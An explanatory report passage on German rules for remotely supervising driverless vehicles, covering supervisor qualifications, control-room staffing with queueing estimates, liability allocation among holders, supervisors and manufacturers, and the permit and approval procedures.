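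The trees support the claim that the decisions are complicated, but they cannot show that a human makes worse decisions than a self-checking vehicle would. One finding suggests a need for more human involvement. In some scenarios, the vehicle would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or outside its design conditions, which led Kröger and Brettin to ask whether someone should monitor it continuously.

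The paper covers only privately used cars, whereas the German government expects commercial fleets. It also overstates the gap in the law by claiming that the rules contain no information on what to do with a defective vehicle. In Germany, section 14(3) requires a human to drive it, or someone to remove it at once if it endangers traffic. The paper is more accurate about the investigation, since the ordinance does not explain how the supervisor should conduct it or compare the risk of staying with the risk of moving.

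### Why a human should check before the restart

The strongest reason for a human check is that the vehicle's self-check may be wrong. If a software error caused the stop, the self-check may contain the same error and miss the problem. The supervisor sees much of the same data but can also question the passengers, call the police or consult a traffic report. A passenger may know that someone is still standing in the doorway, or that the car struck something just before it stopped.

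Passengers lose time if a supervisor wrongly keeps a vehicle at a safe stopping place, but people may be injured if a faulty self-check sends it back into traffic. According to Kröger and Brettin, the international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation after a minimal risk condition.

The paradox is less serious than it sounds, because checking a stationary vehicle is a different task from driving and rarely has to be done in seconds. This argument fails when the vehicle is blocking a motorway lane, because each minute adds to the danger. In that case, section 14(3) requires the vehicle to be removed immediately and investigated later, so the more pressing problem is how quickly a tow truck or a qualified driver can get there.

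German law also allows much of what Kröger and Brettin propose. A vehicle may run a thorough self-check and present the result, as long as the supervisor still investigates before ending the minimal risk condition. As with routine releases, supervisors may approve the restart out of habit. A holder could test for this by occasionally including a simulated fault in training exercises and recording how many supervisors notice it.

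## Staffing the control room

Releasing maneuvers, calling passengers and investigating stops all require a qualified person on duty. Section 14 of the ordinance (AFGBV) regulates who may do this work and who may assist. Neither the Road Traffic Act nor section 14 specifies how many people a shift needs. The holder has to work that out from the size of the fleet, how often the vehicles need help and how long each response takes.

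### Who may be a technical supervisor

The ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr sets four conditions. A technical supervisor needs:

- a degree in mechanical, vehicle, electrical, aerospace or aeronautical engineering, or a state-certified technician's qualification (an advanced vocational certificate) in one of these fields
- successful training on the vehicle in question by its manufacturer
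- a valid driving license for that class of vehicle
- proven reliability

Computer science is not on the list, so a programmer who helped write the driving software would not qualify with that degree alone. The license can also be an obstacle, because a shuttle with more than eight passenger seats counts as a bus and few engineers have a bus license.

To prove reliability, the supervisor submits a criminal record certificate and extracts from the federal registers of driving licenses and of traffic offenses. Anyone with more than three penalty points is excluded. The Bundesrat's interior committee proposed this limit in *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), noting that drivers with four or five points receive a written warning, although they may continue to drive. The enacted wording looks like a drafting error, because it names the license register while the committee's reasons refer to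 the register of offenses.

The ordinance does not require the supervisor to have work experience, so someone with a new bachelor's degree can do the job after the manufacturer's training. Twenty years of running a bus control room does not substitute for the required qualification.

These rules are still in force after the May 2026 amendment. Section 14(2), on helpers, still has the wording the Bundesrat's transport committee proposed in 2022.

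### Helpers without a degree

The dispatcher can still work in the control room as a helper, whom the supervisor may use with the holder's consent. Helpers may drive stopped vehicles manually and take on other parts of the supervisor's work. They need three years' relevant experience but no degree. They may also release maneuvers if they have a license for that class of vehicle. A helper who only talks to passengers needs no license.

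The manufacturer's yearly training for helpers covers handling the vehicle and important changes to it. It ends with a practical test on simulated malfunctions, and the supervisor documents that each helper has passed. A holder with vehicles from two manufacturers therefore needs two courses a year for every helper who works with both.

On the most natural reading, the yearly test applies only to helpers. The supervisor must complete the manufacturer's training once, and section 14 does not require a refresher. The difference is hard to justify, since a software update can change the vehicle's behavior for both. A careful holder would have supervisors take the yearly test too.

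The ministry's draft was stricter, requiring helpers to have a master craftsman's certificate in motor mechanics, or an engineering or technician's qualification with at least three years' work in the field. The Bundesrat's transport committee objected that large fleets would not find enough such people, partly because technical inspection services compete for them. It wanted transport companies to be able to retrain their drivers and control room staff, which would also give those workers a new job prospect. The economic committee feared that staff costs could make some shuttle projects fail and proposed requiring only two years' experience and no practical test.

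The economic committee reported that the states, the ministry and the KBA had discussed the question on 9 March 2022, and that most participants saw no problem in delegating parts of the supervisor's work to specialists trained by the manufacturer. The committee did not say who was in this majority, so the ministry's position is unclear, but the ordinance took effect with the transport committee's version.

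The transport committee also saw no direct safety benefit in requiring the same high qualification of everyone in the control room, because people there are far from the vehicle and cannot change its programming when something goes wrong. But the supervisor is just as far away and has no more access to the software, so if this reasoning makes a degree unnecessary for helpers, it also weakens the case for requiring supervisors to have one.

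The degree is easier to justify for the investigation after a stop, because it takes technical knowledge to work out whether a sensor failed or the software misread a shadow. Judging whether a shuttle can pass a parked van mainly takes experience of traffic, so helpers could sensibly handle most releases and leave the unclear stops to an engineer.

The ordinance leaves open how closely the supervisor must direct the helpers. The committee expected them to work "under the guidance" of a supervisor, but section 14 sets no maximum number of helpers and does not require the supervisor to be in the same room. Running the night shift with two helpers and an engineer on call at home seems defensible if the engineer can be reached at once and can see the vehicle's data, but much less so if the engineer is asleep. A holder considering this arrangement should settle it with the authority before drawing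 up a roster.

### A person or a company

Only a natural person can be a technical supervisor, so section 13(6) of the ordinance requires holders who do not do the job themselves to appoint one. A holder can appoint several supervisors and have them work in shifts, but each must meet the conditions personally. The holder must report staff changes to the authority without delay and submit the new supervisor's papers.

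Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 companies in the digital economy, proposes in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026) that a company should also be eligible as technical supervisor. Employees would then carry out the various tasks on the company's behalf. Bitkom's model is the British "No User in Charge" operator, a company responsible for vehicles in which nobody on board is in charge.

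Bitkom argues that section 14 combines tasks that need different skills. It cites industry standards that separate dealing with vehicles from dealing with people. Under such a system, one employee could calm passengers while another approves maneuvers, and each would need training only for their own task. Bitkom also considers a general degree poor evidence that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. In its view, the degree requirement excludes capable people without measurably improving safety.

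The criticism of the degree requirement has some merit. The manufacturer's training is a more direct test of whether someone can handle the vehicle, and the ordinance already allows people without a degree to release maneuvers. But Bitkom offers no data on how engineers and other staff perform. The experiment by Schrank and colleagues cannot show whether the degree matters, because all participants had a qualifying one.

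Bitkom also overstates how rigid the rules are when it writes that section 14 requires formal degrees even for operational support tasks. Helpers need only experience and training. The division of labor Bitkom wants is already largely possible, as long as at least one qualified supervisor oversees the helpers.

Letting a company be appointed as technical supervisor would mainly change who bears the duties. A company can cover for a sick employee and decide how many people work each shift, which an individual supervisor usually cannot. Someone must still look at the images and decide. If the law named only the company, it could become harder to tell which employee was responsible for a particular vehicle at a given moment. A workable compromise would be to allow the appointment of a company on condition that it records who is on duty for each vehicle. Liability for that person's mistakes is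 a separate matter.

Parliament did not take up the proposal in the amendment that it passed a few weeks after Bitkom's paper.

### How many vehicles per supervisor

The law lets one supervisor oversee any number of vehicles, as long as the supervisor can fulfil the duties for each one. However, when an authority approves an operating area, it can attach conditions needed to ensure adequate staffing. These could presumably include a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor for a particular holder.

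The holder must prove that deactivation and maneuver releases are assured "at all times", words that the Bundesrat's committees added. This more plausibly means that the holder must have enough people to answer in time, which again requires an estimate of how long requests will wait, than that every vehicle needs its own supervisor. The much stricter limit would follow from a literal reading, because a supervisor who is helping one vehicle is not available to any other. That can hardly be the intention, since the German government expected one person to supervise several vehicles.

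The draft ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), includes an official cost estimate, but the estimate does not give a ratio of supervisors to vehicles either. Based on interviews with potential operators, it assumes that each holder runs four vehicles seven days a week and has ten employees to train for supervision. The ten work different shifts, so they do not all watch the four vehicles at once. The interviewees expected to place the task in control rooms that they already had.

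The ministry's estimate allows eight hours of initial training per person and three hours a year after that. The training costs work out at 32.20 euros an hour, the ministry's wage rate for staff with medium qualifications, compared with 56.40 euros for highly qualified staff. The ministry therefore used the wages of ordinary control room staff, although its draft still required engineers and master craftsmen.

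The estimate has a larger gap, because it covers training and report writing but not the hours that supervisors spend on duty. Staffing one desk for 16 hours a day takes 5,840 hours a year, which costs about 188,000 euros even at the lower wage. One such desk for each of the 80 holders assumed in the first year would cost 15 million euros, more than the 10.5 million estimated for all of the holders' yearly compliance costs. Existing staff could do some of this work, but only if they have time to spare.

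Because of these wages, operators care about how many vehicles each desk covers. A desk costs about 47,000 euros per vehicle per year if it covers four vehicles, and about 7,500 euros if it covers 25.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of the workload. Interviewees expected at least 25 fault reports a week for four vehicles, or about six per vehicle. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr put the cost of writing them at 1.8 million euros a year for all 80 holders. That is about 17 euros per report, or roughly half an hour's work at the lower wage. At the same rate, a fleet of 50 vehicles would produce more than 300 reports a week, enough work for about four full-time staff. The number may fall, since the interviewees expected more faults than usual because the technology was new. But a holder who plans only for answering requests will have too few staff.

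### A queueing example

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 50 vehicles. On average, each vehicle requests help once every two hours, and a supervisor takes two minutes to handle a request. The control room then receives 25 requests an hour, and one supervisor can handle 30. Based on these averages, one supervisor appears to be enough, with ten minutes an hour to spare.

But requests arrive at irregular intervals. Sometimes three come within a minute, and the supervisor cannot use earlier idle time to catch up. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average wait for a single supervisor is *λ*/(*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)) hours, where *λ* is the number of requests an hour and *μ* is the number the supervisor can handle an hour. This assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that most are short and a few are long. With 25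 requests an hour and a capacity of 30, the average wait is 25/(30 × 5) hours, or 10 minutes.

When two supervisors share one queue, the average wait is *ρ*²/(*μ*(1 − *ρ*²)), where *ρ* is the share of time each is busy. Here *ρ* is 25/60, so the average wait is about 25 seconds.

| Supervisors on duty | Share of time each is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait before handling starts |
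|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 25 seconds |
| 3 | 28% | 6% | 3 seconds |

Adding a second supervisor cuts the average wait by a factor of 24, and adding a third shortens it by only another 22 seconds. With one supervisor, about 7% of requests wait longer than half an hour. Even the average wait of ten minutes would hold up 100 vehicles behind each stopped one on the road in the earlier example, where the lane carries 600 vehicles an hour.

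The formula somewhat overestimates the wait with a single supervisor because it keeps the rate of new requests constant however many vehicles are already waiting. In practice, a stopped vehicle does not run into new problems. If each of the 50 vehicles sends one request per two hours of actual driving, the average wait falls to about five and a half minutes, which is still far too long for a vehicle standing in a lane.

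The result for one supervisor is also sensitive to handling time. If the average answer takes two and a half minutes instead of two, the supervisor can handle only 24 requests an hour while 25 arrive, and under the formula's assumptions the queue grows without limit. Two supervisors would still keep the average wait under a minute. A holder should therefore measure handling times before setting the roster, since a slow screen or a difficult junction can easily add 30 seconds.

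Rare long cases increase waiting times even more. Suppose that 19 of 20 requests take one minute each, while the twentieth involves an accident and takes 21 minutes. The average request still takes two minutes, but the average wait for a single supervisor rises from 10 to almost 29 minutes, because one accident delays everyone behind it. A helper who takes over the call with the passengers and the emergency services can prevent much of this delay.

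The control room's software should sort requests by urgency instead of by time of arrival. The supervisor has to deactivate a vehicle without culpable delay when it signals the need, so that signal must go ahead of another vehicle's request to pass a parked van.

Supervisors also respond sooner when they share a queue. If the two supervisors divide the fleet and each looks after 25 vehicles, the average wait is 86 seconds instead of 25, because one may be idle while requests pile up for the other. The qualification rules can prevent sharing, since each supervisor needs the manufacturer's training for every model in the fleet and a license for each class. If one supervisor is qualified only for the shuttles and the other only for the delivery vans, the holder has two queues.

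In a small fleet, by contrast, a supervisor has too little to do. If four vehicles each request help once every two hours, the average wait for a single supervisor is only about nine seconds, but that supervisor has no requests to handle for 93% of the shift. This is expensive and makes it more likely that the supervisor will stop paying attention. Holders of small fleets could save money by sharing a control room, provided that its staff are qualified for all their vehicles.

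### When many vehicles ask at once

The calculation assumes that vehicles send requests independently of one another. This is reasonable when the cause is local, such as a parked van or a puddle, but a thunderstorm, power cut, faulty software update or mobile network failure can stop much of a fleet within minutes.

Suppose all 50 vehicles send a request at the same moment and each answer still takes two minutes on average. The table excludes new requests that arrive in the meantime.

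| Supervisors on duty | Average wait | Wait for the last vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 2 | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

Two supervisors keep the average wait to 25 seconds on an ordinary day, but they need almost an hour to clear this queue. To answer the last vehicle within about two minutes, the holder would need 25 people on duty, one for every two vehicles. No holder could afford that for an event that happens a few times a year.

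Each vehicle may also need help repeatedly. If a power cut turns off a district's traffic lights and the vehicles cannot cross the junctions without help, each might send a request every six minutes instead of every two hours. The fleet would then send 500 requests an hour, and 17 supervisors would barely keep up. The answers would probably take longer too, because drivers and pedestrians behave less predictably at a junction without lights.

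A network failure causes a rush of work in the control room only after the connection returns. While the network is down, the vehicles cannot reach the control room. Once it is working again, the supervisor normally has to investigate each stop before the vehicle may continue, so the road stays blocked for much longer than the failure lasted.

Section 1f(2) of the Act obliges the supervisor to evaluate each maneuver using the vehicle's data, even if a single command to release all the vehicles would be quicker. Supervisors can save time by investigating the shared cause only once, but they still have to evaluate each maneuver separately because the traffic around each vehicle is different.

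The approval rules offer little protection against such events. When the authority judges whether an operating area is suitable, it disregards unforeseeable circumstances such as force majeure. The Bundesrat's transport committee considered this acceptable because the vehicles would then enter the minimal risk condition. That reasoning is persuasive for one vehicle that stops at the roadside, but much less so for 50 that stop in the same district during a power cut, when fire engines and ambulances need the roads most.

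Hiring more supervisors is therefore a poor way to handle shared causes, which make many vehicles request help at once. Reducing the number of requests is more effective, for instance by using vehicles that can cross a junction by themselves when its traffic lights are out. A holder can also take vehicles off the road before a forecast storm, or spread software updates over several days so that an error affects only part of the fleet.

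For the remaining cases, the holder needs people on call. Even helpers must meet the rules on experience and training, so the holder cannot use office workers who happen to be free. It has to choose and train the on-call staff well before an outage, and give them access to enough working screens.

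## Who is liable when supervision fails

When a driverless vehicle injures someone, the vehicle's holder is liable even if nobody made a mistake, so the victim will usually claim from the holder's insurer. Fault and defects matter mainly afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover its money from someone else.

| Party | Legal basis | What the claimant must prove, besides the harm | Cap for death and injury |
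|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act | The vehicle's operation caused it | 10 million euros per accident, more for some passenger services |
| Technical supervisor | Section 823 of the Civil Code | A negligent or intentional breach of duty caused it | None |
| Manufacturer | Product Liability Act | A defect caused it | 85 million euros, none under the new EU rules |

### The holder

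Section 7 makes the holder liable for death, injury and property damage because running a motor vehicle is inherently dangerous. The victim does not have to find out whether a sensor, the software or the supervisor failed. The holder avoids liability only if force majeure caused the accident, meaning an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. A software error does not qualify because it comes from inside the vehicle.

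If someone uses the vehicle without the holder's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead of the holder, unless the holder's negligence made this possible. Schwartz (2025) discusses hacking as a "virtual" joyride in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a dissertation on liability for self-driving vehicles. A holder who ignored a security update would probably remain liable for what a hacker did.

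Section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from strict liability, but since the 2021 act this exemption has not covered driverless vehicles in autonomous operation, such as slow shuttles. Section 12 caps the holder's strict liability at 10 million euros for death and injury and 2 million for property damage, twice the amounts for ordinary cars. For paid passenger transport, the cap for death and injury rises by 600,000 euros for each passenger killed or injured beyond the eighth, so it is 12.4 million euros if twelve passengers are hurt.

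The caps do not apply if the holder was negligent, for example by skipping maintenance or putting too few people on a shift. The victim can then claim the full loss under general tort law, but has to prove the negligence.

### The supervisor

Section 18 of the Road Traffic Act presumes that a driver involved in an accident was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply to the technical supervisor, who is not a driver. The 2021 act adapted sections 8, 12, 19 and 24 to driverless vehicles (Kleemann and Arzt, 2021, *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*) but did not change section 18.

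Parliament left supervisors out of section 18 deliberately, since the federal government had rejected the Bundesrat's call for stricter liability. German courts can extend a provision by analogy only to fill a gap that parliament overlooked, so they would find it hard to extend section 18 to supervisors. Schwartz also considers whether section 18 could apply by analogy to the holder or the manufacturer.

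A claimant therefore has to prove that the supervisor was negligent. If the supervisor responded slowly, the claimant has to show culpable delay, which is a vague standard. Kleemann and Arzt find the supervisor's duty to be ready "at any time" hard to define, and note that other lawyers had already criticized the similar duty of Level 3 drivers.

They also consider it unclear in what legal capacity a supervisor works for the holder. German law has two models:

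- Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm that its staff unlawfully cause to others, but can escape by proving that it chose and supervised them carefully.
- Under section 278, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of anyone it uses to perform that contract, and careful selection is no defense.

Both models can apply to the same accident. A passenger who bought a ticket from the holder can rely on section 278, while a pedestrian has no contract and needs section 831. For most victims the difference is small because the holder is strictly liable anyway, but it matters when the loss exceeds the caps on that liability.

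Labor law also partly protects a supervisor who is an employee. If the supervisor was slightly negligent, the employer bears the whole loss. If the negligence was ordinary, the two share the loss, and if it was gross, the supervisor may have to pay most or all of it. The victim can still sue the supervisor for the full amount, but the supervisor can then demand that the employer cover its share.

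### Compulsory insurance

The 2021 act also amended section 1 of the Compulsory Insurance Act, which now requires the holder's liability insurance to cover the technical supervisor. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. Since the supervisor is insured, the insurer normally cannot recover its payment from a supervisor who was merely negligent. The insurance does not cover harm that the supervisor causes intentionally.

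Holders should check the policy's limit for personal injury, because the general compulsory minimum is 7.5 million euros and they may be strictly liable for up to 10 million. They should also check that the policy names helpers, who may release maneuvers too, because the insurance requirement mentions only the technical supervisor.

### The manufacturer

Under the Product Liability Act of 1989, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it put the product on the market.

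The Act covers damage to property only if the property is privately used and is not the product itself. If a defect wrecks a shuttle, the bus company that owns it has to claim for the loss under its purchase contract or general tort law.

The EU has replaced these rules with Directive 2024/2853, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software and AI systems count as products, the caps disappear, and companies must disclose relevant evidence in court, according to DIHK's *Product liability extended*. DIHK, which represents the German chambers of industry and commerce, expects more people to sue. Its comments on the German bill, *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), treat disclosure as a question of procedural fairness.

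The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

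The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) would implement the Directive. The bill had its first reading on 4 March 2026 and is meant to cover products placed on the market from 9 December, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). A shuttle sold in November 2026 would stay under the old rules even if it crashed in 2030, so a holder could have two identical vehicles in its fleet that fall under different rules of proof.

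The holder's insurer pays first and can then try to recover from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude that keeping the holder liable leaves no gaps in the protection of accident victims. In their view, the greatest remaining challenge in bringing the vehicles to market is dividing responsibility between insurers and manufacturers and ensuring the fit with EU law on AI.

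### The supervisor answers late and a car hits the stopped vehicle

Suppose a shuttle stops in its lane and sends a request for a maneuver release. Four minutes later nobody has answered, and a car hits the shuttle from behind, injuring a shuttle passenger and the car's driver.

The shuttle's insurer must compensate the passenger, who need not prove that the supervisor was late. German courts generally treat a vehicle that has stopped in traffic as still in operation, so section 7 applies. The passenger can also claim from the car's insurer, and the two insurers then divide the loss by how much each vehicle contributed to the accident. If the passenger's loss is 40,000 euros and a court attributes 75% of it to the car, the shuttle's insurer pays 40,000 and recovers 30,000 from the car's insurer.

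The car driver's own claim is weaker, because drivers must be able to stop for an obstacle. If liability were divided the same way, a driver who lost 20,000 euros would get 5,000 from the shuttle's insurer.

The supervisor's late response may increase the shuttle's share of liability, but only if the delay contributed to the crash. If the car had hit the shuttle 20 seconds after the shuttle stopped, even an attentive supervisor might not have released it in time. After four minutes, the delay is a more plausible cause, unless oncoming traffic would have kept the shuttle there anyway. The stored data may not include the time of the shuttle's request, so the car's driver may struggle to prove how long the supervisor took to respond.

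Under Section 1g(7), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, third parties can demand the stored data from the holder if they need it to pursue or defend against a claim arising from an accident that involved the vehicle. A supervisor who is sued personally can arguably also obtain the data this way.

The driver might also argue that nobody had put out a warning triangle. Kleemann and Arzt point out that the government, in its reasons for the law, does not explain how an empty vehicle can meet this ordinary duty after a breakdown. The missing triangle could count against the holder because putting one out has nothing to do with the driving itself.

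If the supervisor was playing a game on their phone, they were negligent. If they were the only person on duty and were dealing with another accident, the holder is more likely at fault for having too few staff. The manufacturer could face a claim if the shuttle stopped in the lane when it could have reached a lay-by.

### The supervisor releases a maneuver that the vehicle wrongly judges safe

Suppose a driverless vehicle proposes to pass a parked van using the oncoming lane. The supervisor approves the maneuver, but the vehicle's own check fails to detect a cyclist, and the vehicle hits them.

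If the car hits a cyclist, the holder's insurer pays the cyclist, although it can reduce the amount if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, since the vehicle must check its path and avoid people even after the supervisor has approved a manoeuvre. The manufacturer cannot escape liability to the cyclist by blaming the supervisor, but it can argue that the supervisor's mistake should reduce what the insurer recovers. If the cyclist's loss is 300,000 euros and a court attributes 70% of it to a defect in the car, the insurer recovers 210,000 euros.

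The insurer must first prove a defect. One missed cyclist is not enough, because the public cannot expect a vehicle to detect everyone in all conditions. The insurer would have much stronger evidence if the vehicle had missed cyclists in similar light before, or if its software ignored a cyclist that its sensors had recorded.

In *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, his written evidence for parliament's hearing in May 2021, the lawyer Hessel (2021) called for decisions by such systems to be traceable, arguing that it is otherwise hard to tell whether the programming or the hardware caused an error. In this example, the cause could determine whether the manufacturer pays for faulty software or the holder pays for failing to maintain a camera.

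The supervisor was negligent if the cyclist was clearly visible on the screen. They may also have been negligent if the van hid so much of the road that they could not judge the situation, because they should then have withheld the release. If the picture was good and the cyclist appeared only afterwards, the supervisor did nothing wrong. The holder need not store the images, and a lack of images usually helps the supervisor because the claimant bears the burden of proof.

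### The vehicle never sends the request

Suppose a vehicle misreads the cones at a roadworks site, drives on without alerting the technical supervisor, and hits a worker. The holder's insurer again pays first, and the worker does not have to explain why the vehicle sent no alert.

The supervisor will usually not be liable, because they have no duty to watch a journey that produces no signals. This could change if the vehicle had reported a dirty camera ten minutes earlier and the supervisor had ignored the report. Liability is less certain if the supervisor happened to be watching and saw the danger. Section 1f contains no express duty for this case, but a court might find one in general tort law, since the supervisor could have deactivated the vehicle.

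The insurer's best chance of recovering the money is a claim against the manufacturer. The vehicle must recognize its own limits, and the manufacturer has formally declared that it does. But the insurer has to prove that the vehicle should have detected this limit, and a request that was never sent leaves no entry in the data. The position, speed and software version show what the vehicle did, but not how it interpreted the cones. That information is probably in the manufacturer's development and test records.

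The new EU rules would help most here. The insurer can take over the worker's claim and ask the court to order disclosure of those records. If the vehicle failed to meet the legal requirement to recognize its limits, the court may also presume a defect. The manufacturer could respond that the holder didn't install an update that would have prevented the accident.

### Whether the holder carries too much

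Kleemann and Arzt criticize the 2021 act for placing most responsibilities on the holder while creating duties that a private person can hardly meet. For instance, a private owner would have to get an operating area approved and arrange technical supervision. They call the act a patchwork that parliament rushed through before an election, and ask why it did not give more consideration to private users.

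In its 2021 bill, the government assumed that there would be no private holders for now. The Bundesrat's printed version of the draft ordinance (2022) gives a yearly compliance cost that works out to about 131,000 euros for each of the 80 commercial holders expected in the first year. A bus company may be able to afford this, but hardly anyone would pay it to run a family car.

The criticism is therefore sound for private cars but matters less for commercial fleets, which can hire supervisors and negotiate with manufacturers and insurers. Kleemann and Arzt also doubt that holders can store the required data when the manufacturer designs the vehicle. Section 1g(3) partly addresses this concern by requiring manufacturers to make storage possible.

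Hessel raised similar concerns before the act passed, observing that responsibility was moving from the driver to manufacturers and operators, who are far from the scene of the accident. He considered the bill suitable for test operation but largely inadequate for private use. He also wanted the manufacturer, rather than the holder, to be responsible for data protection.

The consumer federation vzbv wanted to change the liability rules. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung* (2021), the Green member Stefan Gelbhaar asked its representative, Marion Jungbluth, why it considered the existing rules insufficient and what it proposed instead. He also asked about its call for separate rules for private vehicles. During the debate on the 2017 act, vzbv (2016) had already called for strict manufacturer liability in the Road Traffic Act.

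Strict manufacturer liability would do little for the injured worker or cyclist, who can already claim from the holder's insurer. It would mainly help holders and their insurers, who would no longer have to prove a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer. Manufacturers would probably raise their prices, but they would also have more reason to correct the software and prevent further accidents.

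Schwartz examines this option and several others, including treating the manufacturer as a holder, collective insurance and legal personality for the vehicle. His chapters on reform also cover making it easier to prove claims against manufacturers and special disclosure duties in the Road Traffic Act. A manufacturer that runs its own fleet is already the holder, so its insurer has no separate manufacturer from which to recover.

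## What the authorities check and what they have approved

A driverless vehicle needs three decisions before it can enter regular service. The KBA permits the vehicle, a state or federal authority approves the operating area, and the registration office registers the vehicle. Only the decision on the operating area covers the holder's control room.

### The KBA's operating permit

Under the ordinance (AFGBV) of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, a manufacturer applying for the permit must submit the operating manual, a safety concept, an IT security concept, a description of the vehicle's functions and a catalogue of test scenarios. It must also prove that the vehicle can handle conditions that may occur in its operating area but that tests cannot reproduce. The KBA checks the documents, with help from the Federal Office for Information Security on the IT part, and inspects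 a vehicle to see whether it has the security measures the manufacturer describes.

The tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. Testers may deliberately introduce faults and take the vehicle outside its intended operating area.

The operating manual matters most for supervision, because one of its purposes is to let the supervisor react correctly to faults. The security concept covers the radio link. Testers can also cut the link or disable a camera to see whether the vehicle stops and, if it still can, alerts the supervisor. They cannot check whether a supervisor will respond, because the manufacturer may not have sold the vehicle to a holder yet.

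The KBA must approve any later change to the vehicle before use, which on a strict reading includes every software update. Bitkom fears this would leave vehicles idle for long periods and wants the authorities to grade software changes by their relevance to the approval. That seems sensible as long as the authorities still treat changes to the vehicle's requests for help strictly. An update that makes a shuttle request help ten seconds later changes the supervisor's job, even if the shuttle drives exactly as before.

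The KBA must revoke the permit if, among other grounds, it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. No vehicle could meet that standard if it were taken literally. The KBA can also suspend the permit while it investigates a suspicion. Bitkom wants it to announce a possible revocation first, to give the manufacturer time to respond. But the notice period would leave vehicles on the road even if they had just failed to stop for pedestrians.

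### The approval of the operating area

The holder applies for approval of the area with a digital map, a description of the service and the papers of the people involved. The holder must prove that deactivation and maneuver releases are possible throughout the area at all times, but need only declare that it has the required staff, rooms and computer systems. The authority may ask for more, and it should, because it may approve the area only if those staffing and equipment conditions are met.

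The ordinance does not specify what counts as proof. The holder could start by measuring radio coverage on every street, preferably repeating the measurements at rush hour, when many phones share the network. This would show that a command can reach the vehicle. To show that somebody will send the command, the holder could send test requests to the control room during a night shift and submit the response times.

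The authority also checks whether, according to its operating permit, the vehicle can handle the area, whether the roads meet the vehicle's technical needs, and whether the vehicle would add considerably to the usual risk of local traffic. It consults the municipality concerned but does not need its consent. If the area crosses a state border, each state decides for its own part, and a federal company decides for the motorways.

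If the authority learns that deactivation or releases are no longer assured, it must revoke the approval. Suspension, the milder option, expressly covers only temporary problems with the road infrastructure. Bitkom therefore worries that an authority could revoke an approval over a brief network failure. It wants "at all times" to mean continuous performance with suitable backups, so that a switch between two networks would not count as a breach.

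Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act already requires the vehicle to stop if the link breaks, so a short gap is hardly a reason to close the whole area, although the wording gives that worry some basis. It is harder to say how many gaps are too many. If a holder promises 99.9% availability and runs its vehicles 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year, the link could be down for almost six hours a year. That could be one outage lasting an afternoon or 21,000 gaps of one second each, so an authority needs to know how long the gaps last and where they occur.

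### Registration and the checks that follow

Registration adds almost no checks on supervision. *Die Zulassung von Kraftfahrzeugen* (2023), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains that the registration office assigns any motor vehicle a number, stamps the plates and issues a certificate. For a driverless vehicle, the office must also see the operating permit and the approval of the operating area, and it enters both in the certificate. If the area approval lapses, the holder must have the vehicle taken out of service without delay. The holder can therefore lose the registration too if the control room can no longer do its job.

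Bitkom objects that changing the approved operating area means changing the certificate of every vehicle in the fleet. It proposes keeping the area approval in a separate document. There is no sign in the registration procedure that this would make anyone less safe.

Once the vehicle is in service, the holder must take it for a test drive every day before operation and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tires, chassis, sensors and other safety systems. The vehicle also needs a fuller inspection every 90 days and the official roadworthiness test every six months. The daily list does not expressly mention the radio link or the control room. A holder could close this gap with little effort by having the supervisor deactivate the vehicle once during each test drive.

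Bitkom would replace the compulsory test drive with automated self-diagnosis where possible, and let manufacturers set the inspection intervals. Self-diagnosis can find a failed sensor without moving the vehicle, but it is a less convincing test of the whole chain from the vehicle to the supervisor and back.

### Why test permits say little about remote supervision

Developers do not need the operating permit or the area approval if they get a test permit under section 1i. The KBA usually issues this permit for up to four years and can extend it by two years at a time. Developers must still register the vehicle, and its registration certificate must mention the test permit. The vehicle needs an ordinary approval before it is converted, and the holder must submit a plan of what it wants to develop and test.

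| | Test permit | Regular operation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's location | On site | Anywhere with a working link |
| Monitoring | Permanent | Not required |
| Override on site | Must be possible at all times | Not required while driving autonomously |
| Technical rules in section 1e | The KBA may grant exceptions | Apply in full, or through a recognized approval |

The KBA can waive many rules for a test, but not those in section 16 of the ordinance, which requires a supervisor on site. "On site" does not necessarily mean inside the vehicle, but according to Bitkom, the authorities in practice expect a responsible person to be physically present throughout.

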